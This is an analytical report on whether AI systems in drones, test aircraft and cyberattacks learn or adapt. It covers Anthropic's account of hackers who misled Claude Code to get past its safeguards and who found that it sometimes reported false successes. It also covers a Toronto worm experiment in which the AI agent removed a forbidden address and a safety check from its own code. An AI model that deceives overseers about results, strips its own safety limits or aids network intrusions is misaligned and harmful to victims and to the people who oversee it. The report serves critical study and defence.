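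The supply of footage keeps growing. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of it, which would take one person 57 years to watch nonstop. That total overstates the footage's value, because much of any surveillance flight shows empty fields and someone has to label the rest.

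Russia runs a similar cycle. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a summary of a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, says Russian forces test existing AI tools in combat and spread the ones that work. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes the same approach to developing the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. Its makers test improvised changes in combat, standardise the successful ones and drop the others, in a cycle that CSIS says takes weeks.

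The clearest account of how long it takes to respond to a new weapon concerns Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples to train on, then updates all the stations remotely. An attack drone may take longer to update because its developers need pictures of the new camouflage or decoy, and drones already in crates near the front keep the old software until someone changes it.

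CSIS also writes that the software in use was limited to basic recognition and tracking, and that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain it on new combat data. In the same study, CSIS says that machine learning allows a weapon "to learn from each operation" and improve its accuracy over time, which could be mistaken for a description of online learning.

### AI pilots on test aircraft

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme first uploaded AI pilots to it in December 2022 (DARPA, 2023). Engineers call these pilots "agents", but they are programs trained to fly by reinforcement learning, not language models with tools.

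*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the AI programs learned to dogfight over "billions" of simulated runs, with rewards for good moves. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but at that stage they had no rules against overloading the airframe. Developers added those limits before the first live flights.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News (2024) reports that the two human pilots in the X-62A's cockpit could switch from one AI pilot to another in flight and never had to take over the controls. Officials declined to say how often the AI won.

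Engineers made most of the software changes between flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes sent them up after take-off. People wrote even the mid-flight updates and decided to send them, so the aircraft was not learning in the air.

Later tests shortened the cycle. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that an AI pilot on the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile in late 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how its engineers recreated the AI's flight behaviour in simulation, corrected it, tested the correction and sent an update to the aircraft within hours. They also tried out monitoring software that compared the AI's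 behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Such software can warn a crew that the AI is in a situation it can't handle, but it doesn't retrain the AI.

Helsing, a German defence company, took a similar approach with Centaur, an AI pilot for combat at distances where the opponents can't see each other. Centaur learned by practising against copies of itself. It flew three times on a Swedish Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It processed data from the jet's sensors, manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D and signalled when the pilot should fire simulated missiles. Helsing (2025) says a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data from a supporting radar aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

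Antoine Bordes of Helsing said that by the third flight Centaur had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot years in only a few hours. All of that experience was simulated. United24 Media, citing the *Financial Times*, reports a million flight hours in 72 hours, 200 times the 5,000 hours a human fighter pilot flies in an average career. Such practice helps only to the extent that the simulator resembles real combat. Bordes counted the ability to "change and update" the model among the project's main successes.

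The tests have become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A had flown without real-world sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the aircraft carried an infrared sensor pod, and AI pilots used its data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company doesn't say that the T-38 tried to deceive the sensor, so the result provides little evidence of how the AI pilots would perform against an opponent that fights back.

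The update times for these systems cover very different kinds of work:

| System | What people changed | Time | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvook acoustic sensors | Recognition of a new sound | About a week to collect examples | CSIS, from interviews |
| Geran attack drone | Design and equipment | Weeks | CSIS |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | AI pilot | Between flights, sometimes after take-off | Officials, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
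| X-62A missile evasion, 2025 | AI pilot | Hours | Lockheed Martin, the developer |

The X-62A's times are so short partly because it is one experimental aircraft with safety pilots aboard and engineers close by. Testing a jamming update for the ordinary F-16 takes about nine months even in an emergency, according to estimates Vedula and colleagues collected. A fleet of aircraft retrained between missions would need much of that testing too.

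### Swarms that coordinate and swarms that learn

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up the work with little human direction. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions using software from the company Swarmer that lets the drones decide which of them strikes first. It also reports that swarms have been much harder to build than developers expected. In March 2025, CSIS said that swarming was still at the stage of small-scale experiments, and that drones able to communicate, decide and adapt together did not yet exist.

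Swarmer's missions don't necessarily contradict that, because a group can coordinate by fixed rules. Suppose three drones approach two vehicles. Each drone calculates its flight time to each vehicle, and the one that can reach a vehicle soonest attacks it. If gunfire brings that drone down, the others repeat the calculation and the next quickest replaces it. If a vehicle is still moving after a hit, the third drone attacks it. A programmer could write all these rules on one page, and the swarm would follow the same rules the next day, even though it would look to the people in the vehicles as if it were learning from its losses.

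A learning swarm would carry information from one mission to the next. After losing three drones on the eastern approach, for example, it might lower a stored estimate of how safe such approaches are, and later swarms would start with the new estimate. Video of one attack can't show whether a swarm learns. An observer would have to see the same software handle a similar situation better the second time, and know that no engineer had changed it in between. A promotional film, such as the one Literary Hub describes for Lanius, a swarming drone from the Israeli company Elbit, can't provide that evidence.

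Swarms have one advantage for learning, because ten drones produce ten times as many results as one. But the drones can pool those results only by radio, and jamming may cut that link just when the swarm most needs to change its behaviour.

### Why developers freeze the model in flight

Training a neural network takes more computing than running it. A chip running the network has to store the parameters and work through the layers in turn. During training, it also has to keep the intermediate results from every layer and calculate a correction for each parameter. Common training methods also store two running averages per parameter, which brings the memory needed to about four times that of the parameters, before counting the intermediate results. A $50 module that already has to process about 30 video frames a second has little memory or computing power to spare.

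The drone also gets too few examples to learn from. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Its camera records about 320 frames in that time, but they yield only one result, at the moment of impact. Engineers would need about 290 attacks with each version to tell one that hits 80% of the time from one that hits 70%, and even then they would miss the difference one time in five. Each one-way drone makes only one attack, but a large fleet can supply that many in a short time.

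Even that one result may be unreliable. The video ends on impact, so it usually takes a second drone to show whether the target was destroyed, damaged or a decoy. A drone that counted every impact as a success would learn to prefer decoys that are easy to hit. Attacks that jamming defeats early are also the most likely to leave no footage, so a dataset of the videos that engineers do receive will make the drones look better than they are. Test aircraft avoid some of these problems, but when their missiles are simulated, whether a shot counts as a hit depends on the simulation.

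Safety testing is another reason to retrain models between missions rather than in flight. The Avengers team tests each new model on footage that wasn't used to train it. A model that changed in flight would be used without this test, and learning to recognise a new camouflage pattern might make it worse at telling an army truck from a civilian one. Every drone in the fleet could also end up with a slightly different model. To recreate an accident in simulation, engineers would need the exact parameters the drone had at the time, which may have been destroyed with it.

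Even models that stay fixed after training are difficult to certify. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no path to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). A model that rewrites itself would be even harder to certify, and it also complicates the legal review of new weapons.

### What could change this

Some of these obstacles are already shrinking. More than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine carry Nvidia computers far more powerful than the chips on a cheap FPV drone. Drones that drop a bomb and fly home can keep a record of the attack for their next one. The Fourth Law was testing such a system in the laboratory when CSIS interviewed the company. Developers could also let a drone adjust only a few of its model's settings, which needs less memory and fewer examples than retraining the whole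 model.

One way researchers are trying to make these aircraft safer is to place a separate filter between the pilot, human or AI, and the controls. The filter continually calculates whether a backup manoeuvre could still bring the aircraft to safety, and overrides or softens any command that would remove that option. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter in simulation, where it corrected a neural network flying a model of the X-62A. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), researchers describe flying one on the real aircraft in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, and the filter kept the aircraft within them in all 14 tests.

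If the filter works regardless of the commands it receives, testers could certify it and let the AI issuing those commands keep learning. Those flights didn't test this, because a person gave the commands. A filter can also enforce only rules that engineers can express as a calculation, such as a minimum altitude or a map boundary. Nobody has a comparable formula for telling a tank from a tractor on camera, and target recognition is the part of the system that new camouflage makes obsolete.

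The faster drones can be retrained on the ground, the less they gain from learning in flight. Suppose a drone hits its target 75% of the time with current software and 40% of the time after the enemy introduces a new disguise, which happens every 30 days. If retraining takes three weeks, the average hit rate is about 51%. If it takes one week, the average is 67%, and a drone that adapted instantly would gain only another eight percentage points. But if the enemy changes its disguise every week, each weekly update arrives just as it goes out of date, and the average stays at 40%. Learning in flight would then raise the average by 35 points, provided that the drone could distinguish hitting a real target from hitting a decoy.

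## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out with Claude

Software that is breaking into a computer network can try many steps in an hour and use each result to choose the next, while an attack drone gets only one result per flight. In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its language model, Claude, to break into networks in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

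Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, testified under oath about the case in December 2025. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Automated monitoring flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

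Claude is a closed model, so banning an account cut off the agents that ran on it. The bans couldn't recover stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks. Two weeks is also a long time for such an attack, since an agent that needs four hours to find and exploit a flaw could do so 84 times in that period if it ran nonstop.

### Who did what

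The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. They built a framework around it, software that gave tasks to many copies of the model, stored the results and moved each attack from one stage to the next. They also misled the model about their purpose. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part.

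| Stage | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and started the framework | Very little |
| Surveying the target | Reviewed the findings before the next stage | Listed the target's systems and possible weak points |
| Breaking in | Approved the attack | Looked for a usable flaw, tested it, reported on it and, after approval, used it |
| Spreading through the network | Approved the use of stolen passwords and entry to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened |
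| Taking data | Decided what to take and keep | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Used the records to plan and to hand work over | Wrote up every stage |

The results of each stage determined what the agents tried in the next. They used the survey to choose which systems to test, and the target's responses to judge whether a flaw was usable. A stolen password might open a system that held more passwords. Anthropic described the framework as "adapting subsequent requests based on discovered information". Nobody could have scripted every step in advance, because the steps depended on what each network contained.

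Anthropic gives working times for two examples. The agents took one to four hours to find and exploit one flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. The agents took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The person therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the combined working time.

Those figures leave out any time the agents spent waiting for approval. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham testified that it also took lunch breaks. Nine hours a day for five days is 45 hours, or 27% of a week. An agent that finished its survey just after six on a Friday might have waited nearly 63 hours for someone to read it. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, predicted at the same hearing that AI agents would free attackers from the need for food or sleep, but this group was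 still limited by its operators' working hours.

### What the 80–90% estimate measures

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work, meaning the searching, testing, copying and sorting, but not the decisions about whom to attack and when to proceed. It based the estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests to Claude. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary of the case and corrected this the next day.

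Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each request. But an ordinary script can work that fast, so speed alone doesn't show how many of the choices the model made and how many the framework's builders had fixed beforehand. The volume of data is more informative, because Claude took in far more material than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a human reader.

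The estimate leaves out the work of building the framework. Suppose people spend 200 hours building it, and each attack on an organisation then takes 100 hours of work, of which the agents do 85. With the building time included, the agents have done 28% of the total work after one attack and 80% after 30 attacks with the same framework. The omission therefore matters much more for a group starting from nothing than for one that already has a working system or can get a copy of someone else's.

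Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude. If the operators checked passwords by hand or studied a target with other software, that work isn't counted. A share of the work also doesn't reflect how important each part was. Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack, and a refusal at any of them could have stopped it.

The 80–90% figure includes work that failed, and most of the attempted break-ins did fail, so it is not a success rate either. Some readers took it for one. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to deal with refusals and nonsense, but the attackers had to deal with nonsense too.

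Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using older methods would have done better. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether older methods would have done better, because there is no comparison group. But automation can be useful even with a low success rate if each attempt takes little effort. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. Suppose that an operator working alone could attack three organisations and get into one, while the same operator with agents could attack 30 and get into four. The success rate would fall from 33% to 13%, but the number of victims would quadruple. The number of failed attacks would also rise from two to 26, and someone might notice any of them.

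### When the attack's own reports are wrong

Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data, according to Anthropic. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

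The decoy that Wang and colleagues built, described earlier, misled attacking agents by giving them false feedback. In this campaign the attackers received false feedback without any defender supplying it. Some of these errors are easy to correct. An agent can test a password within seconds by trying it on the target's system, though a run of rejected passwords may alert the defenders. A mistake about whether a document is valuable is much harder to correct, because the target's network won't respond differently if the document is already public. Someone has to know that it is public or find out.

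False reports of success do the most damage when real successes are rare. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose agents attack 30 organisations and get into five. They report all five, but they also report success in a fifth of the 25 attacks that failed, so half of their ten reported successes are false. Without a human check, they would go on to the next stage in all ten cases, and in five of them they would be searching for data in a network they had never entered. If they had got into 15 organisations, the same error rate would produce only three false reports among 18.

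Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on a live network, although only 82% of the flaws it reported were valid. If three steps in a row each depended on a finding of that quality, with independent errors and no checks, all three findings would be right only 55% of the time.

Graham listed the need for human approval as a separate limitation, but that need may not have been entirely technical. An intelligence service might want an officer to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry even if its software were completely reliable, so the number of approvals doesn't show how far the agents could have got alone. Models have also improved since, as the AI Security Institute's tests of two newer OpenAI models showed.

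### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results had been.

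Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham said under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including rival AI developers. Sharing them would help those partners protect themselves, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report on later cases did include indicators, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded it.

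Beaumont also said that the attackers had used off-the-shelf methods that defenders could already detect. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the methods were familiar, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new ones. The disagreement is over how much that matters. Ars Technica reports that many researchers compare AI to decades-old hacking toolkits, which were useful but didn't make attacks much more severe. The comparison is fair for the individual methods, but someone using a toolkit normally has to read its output and decide what to do next, and in this campaign the agents did most of that.

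*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes a position between the two. It considers the autonomy a notable development, but argues that attacks like these exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and don't make good security obsolete. It also notes that the operation's impact is unknown. If IAPS is right, organisations need the same protections as before, but smaller organisations that were once not worth a skilled hacker's time may now need them more urgently.

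Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. In its report, it advises security teams to try using AI for defence, which it sells. Graham used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are based. But Anthropic also admits in the report that attackers got past its safeguards and that its product made things up. The commercial interest is a good reason to distrust words like "unprecedented", but a weaker reason to think the company invented the attacks.

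The report gave no evidence for blaming China. One critic asked Claude about this, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes the response that there was no evidence "whatsoever". Graham and Klein later cited network infrastructure that pointed to China, targets that matched the Chinese government's known interests, and activity that followed Chinese working hours and holidays. The hours are weak evidence, because Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone and anyone can keep a false schedule. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the details.

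Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. The group also went to great lengths to hide where its requests came from, which suggests it did not want attention.

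### What kind of adaptation this was

The campaign showed run-time adaptation, because the agents changed their plans as results came in. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude's parameters changed. The agents kept records over several days so they could resume an attack where they had left off. But the framework ran attacks in parallel and kept a separate record for each target. These records would have helped an agent remember what it had found in one network, without making it better at breaking into the next.

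The framework could have improved itself if its agents had learned from records of earlier attacks. To show that this happened, Anthropic would need to compare early and late targets of similar difficulty and rule out improvements that people made to the framework in between. It hasn't published that comparison. It also hasn't shown that adapting during an attack raised the success rate, since nobody knows how a fixed script would have done against the same 30 organisations.

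An agent could act on a result within seconds, but at the most important points it had to wait for a person. Those waits gave defenders who had noticed the intruder some of the time they would have had between attacks by human hackers. An attacker could remove the waits by letting the agents approve their own next steps, but would lose the human check that caught invented passwords and false successes. Losing that check matters less as models make fewer mistakes. Jeff Sims, a security researcher quoted in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, expected machines to take over the remaining decisions soon. In the cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people still largely chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026).

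## The 2026 experiment with an adaptive computer worm

The hackers who used Claude approved each stage of an attack, and lost their access when Anthropic banned their accounts. A worm spreads without anyone's approval after its release, but until recently worms could break in only by methods their makers had chosen in advance. In June 2026 Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published the preprint *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It describes a worm containing an AI agent that works out a separate attack on each computer.

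### Worms with a fixed set of exploits

WannaCry appeared in May 2017 and infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). It locked their files, demanded payment in bitcoin and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It exploited a single Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. NotPetya used the same flaw in June 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

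WannaCry had no way into a machine with the patch installed, so patched machines couldn't spread it. NotPetya was harder to stop because it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. It could infect a patched computer that accepted an administrator's password found on an unpatched one. Guan and colleagues write that patching a fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to stop worms, which is truer of WannaCry than of NotPetya. But NotPetya's makers, like WannaCry's, had chosen how it would spread before releasing it, so defenders could study both of its methods and block them everywhere.

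Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, says in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that an AI worm removes this option because defenders would have to anticipate every weakness their devices might have.

### The test network

The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers, running on the laboratory's own servers. The network included Linux and Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers cut it off from the internet and planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some weaknesses were catalogued software flaws, and others were setup mistakes, such as a default password. The worm didn't have to discover any previously unknown flaws.

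The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Every run began with one copy of the worm, which had no map of the network or list of its weaknesses and got no human help after it started. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Copies on machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to a GPU elsewhere.

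The researchers counted a machine as controlled only if the worm had gained administrator privileges on it. They also inspected the machines directly, because the worm could have altered its own logs.

| Result per run | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | ±1.7 |
| Machines controlled | 23.1 | ±3.9 |
| Machines the worm copied itself to | 20.4 | ±3.2 |
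| Generations of copies | 5.1 | ±1.1 |

The first worm's copies are generation one, their copies are generation two, and so on. Two runs reached a seventh generation.

The preprint gives the share of the network that the worm controlled as 73.8%, and several news reports repeat the figure. But the worm controlled 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited, 23.1 out of 31.3. The preprint's figure for the share of machines the worm copied itself to, 61.8%, is correct.

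The worm relied heavily on repeated attempts. When one copy failed to break into a machine, another could try later. The researchers report a 44% success rate per attempt, though their machine-by-machine counts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. In two-thirds of the failed attempts, the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method but written faulty code.

Repeated attempts helped much less against difficult machines. The AI worm compromised one web server in all 15 attempts, but another in only 1 of 54. One machine had the flaw that WannaCry used, and the worm took control of it in only 8 of 30 attempts. A worm built around a single exploit can be much more reliable against the flaw it targets.

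The researchers didn't release a scripted worm on the same network for comparison. They intended ten of the machines to be breached through catalogued software flaws, and a script could have carried a ready-made exploit for each. The other machines had weak passwords and careless settings, which would have been harder to script for. The worm's reasoning probably helped most on those machines, but without the comparison nobody can say how much.

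Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, says of the worm in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, "Patch one hole, and it finds another." The experiment supports this for a whole network, because patching one machine's flaw would have left most of the other machines open. It didn't test the claim for a single machine, because the researchers list one planned route into each and never repaired a machine during a run to see whether the worm would find a second.

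### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. It succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on the first machine, 13 of 23 on the second and 13 of 27 on the third.

This success rate is higher than the worm's average because the researchers gave the agent a searchable store of published material about the flaws. For two of the three flaws, this material included public instructions for exploiting them. The test therefore shows that the agent could follow new instructions and make them work on a particular machine, which is easier than devising an attack from a short warning. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, describes the worm as reading new security warnings online, but the test network had no internet connection.

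Even so, a worm that can do this isn't limited to the information in its model's training data. It also doesn't have to be very fast, because many organisations are slow to install patches. The Toronto worm took about five days to control half the network, whereas many organisations still hadn't patched the flaw WannaCry exploited two months after the fix was released. Human attackers can be faster than the worm, and were exploiting one of the three 2026 flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

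### What stolen computing power is worth

Guan and colleagues argue that such worms would change the economics of attacks. A skilled team can tailor an attack to one organisation, but its time is expensive, so it concentrates on valuable targets. A traditional worm reaches many machines cheaply, but only those with the flaw it exploits. An AI worm could tailor its attacks without human labour. It would also run its model on GPUs it had taken over, so each additional victim would cost the attacker nothing. Papernot told eNCA that even a corner coffee shop would become a useful launchpad for attacks on others.

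WannaCry's marginal cost was also close to zero, so what's new is that this worm tailors its attacks for free. Stealing GPUs saves the attacker the cost of renting them, which can be roughly estimated from the experiment. The 15 runs shared 30 of the laboratory's GPUs for seven days, or two GPUs and 336 GPU-hours per run. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a run would cost $840, or about $41 for each machine the worm copied itself to.

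An attacker would pay $41 to get into a bank, and a human expert would charge far more, so most of the saving on valuable targets comes from replacing the expert. Stolen GPUs matter more for targets like a coffee shop's laptop, which may not be worth $41 to anyone. They also partly protect the worm, because no cloud company can stop it by closing an account.

The worm works only if it can find suitable GPUs. The researchers estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with enough memory for the model. But many offices have no such chip, whereas five of the test network's 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts. In an office without one, the worm would have to send its queries to an outside GPU, and a defender could block that traffic.

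The main runs didn't test whether the worm could run on stolen GPUs. The team had too few GPUs to equip every simulated network, so it let the worm use the laboratory's GPUs throughout, even after the worm had captured a machine that was supposed to have its own. In a separate test, the team gave the worm administrator passwords for the five GPU machines, and the worm got both its model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts. In the main runs, it gained control of those same machines in 56 of 108 attempts. If the two steps are independent, about 36% of attempts would complete both. A worm with several tries could probably acquire GPUs this way, but the experiment didn't show one running on stolen GPUs for a week.

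The shared GPUs may also have affected how the worm spread. A worm normally spreads faster as it grows because each new copy attacks more machines. In these runs, the number of controlled machines rose at a steady rate and then more slowly, possibly because new copies brought no new GPUs and all had to share capacity for about ten requests at a time. A worm that actually captured GPUs might speed up as it spread. The researchers acknowledge that it might also start more slowly than the Toronto worm if it began with only one GPU.

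Each new victim is another chance for someone to notice the worm, so spreading it carries risk even when the marginal cost is zero. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Goldman that a worm of this kind has to move large model files between computers, which creates unusual traffic. He expects this traffic to help defenders less as models get smaller.

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI agents might be months away from copying themselves across household devices, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that the warning concerned small models. A worm that could run on such devices wouldn't need an 80-gigabyte GPU. But a model that fits on a television would have to be much smaller than the Toronto model, which failed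 in most of its attempts.

### What changed as the worm spread

Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, quotes David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist outside the team, as saying that "because this is AI powered, it can learn." Lie is right if learning includes finding something out and acting on it, but the worm didn't do any online learning. The researchers didn't change the parameters of the model they downloaded or instruct the worm to change them as it spread, so the twentieth copy used the same model as the first.

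The worm's plans and notes did change, as each agent recorded what it had tried and used the record to avoid repeating failures. The copies also shared information, so when one found a password, the others could use it. They needed this because the intended way into five of the machines was a password from elsewhere on the network.

Later copies could therefore have done better than earlier ones without any change to the model, but the researchers don't report success rates by generation. Those rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because the first copies infect the easy machines and leave the difficult ones. Suppose every copy succeeds in 80% of attempts on easy machines and 10% of attempts on difficult ones. If nine in ten early attempts are on easy machines, the early success rate is 73%. If only one in ten later attempts is on an easy machine, the rate falls to 17%, although the copies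 are equally good. To find out whether the notes helped, the researchers would have to test copies with and without notes on the same targets.

An accident showed how much a stored note can affect the worm's spread. In one run, the researchers mistakenly included a file containing the network's administrator passwords with the worm, so they left the run out of their results. An agent found the passwords and shared them, and the worm spread much faster. After 80 hours, the team shut down the copies but missed one that still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

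Those passwords would have been useless on any other network. The worm as a whole got better at attacking one set of machines, but this doesn't show that it got better at breaking into machines in general. To show that, the researchers would have to move an experienced copy to an unfamiliar network and compare it with a fresh copy there.

The agent also occasionally rewrote its own code without being told to. It took a target off a list of forbidden addresses and removed a safety check that was stopping new copies from starting. These edits didn't make the model better at finding or exploiting flaws. Because the researchers had seen the agent make such edits, they didn't rely on safety limits inside the worm. They placed their main barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach them, and it never escaped.

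### What the researchers withheld

The team has not named the model or released the worm. It also withheld much of the design of the software around the model, and it chose not to build features that would have helped the worm hide. Before publication, the team consulted its university and Canadian government bodies. The team is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access.

The researchers say on the website for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that criminals and states are probably doing similar work, so keeping quiet would leave defenders unprepared. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, makes the same assumption about attackers.

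Withholding the worm's design makes it harder to copy, but also makes the central claim harder to check. The researchers argue that small models can already reason well enough for these attacks and mainly lack technical knowledge, which their software supplied. Outsiders can't see how detailed that guidance was. If it gave step-by-step instructions for most of the planted weaknesses, the worm would have been closer to a script with a large library of instructions than the researchers suggest. But the worm did about as well against weaknesses with no ready-made exploit as against catalogued flaws, which suggests it was more than that.

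### What a defended network would change

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment." Every machine had a weakness and could connect to every other. No machine ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders.

The share of vulnerable machines alone could make a large difference to the result. The worm made about 66 attempts per run. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the worm chose its targets at random, six or seven of those attempts would be on vulnerable machines. At a 34% success rate, the worm would control about two machines in a week instead of 23. This estimate is probably too low, since the worm might give up sooner on well-protected machines and have time for more attempts.

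The worm was also noisy, making about 44 failed attempts per run. Agee thinks that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of its behaviour. If each failure had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a run would have about a 90% chance of raising at least one. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, told The Star that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences."

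The worm didn't try to hide, though, as a criminal's version would. The researchers expect that a worm could use the same reasoning to avoid detection, but they deliberately didn't test this. One alarm might not be enough to stop the worm either, because defenders would have to find every copy. The Toronto team missed one even though it had complete control of its network.

The experiment doesn't support Papernot's claim to The Star that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system". The worm broke into two of the machines only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts, although both had a planted weakness. The team says that even basic division of the network into separate parts would have greatly limited the spread. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that the claim that the worm could target almost any device was "technically correct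 and emotionally misleading", since any device with vulnerable software is open to attack.

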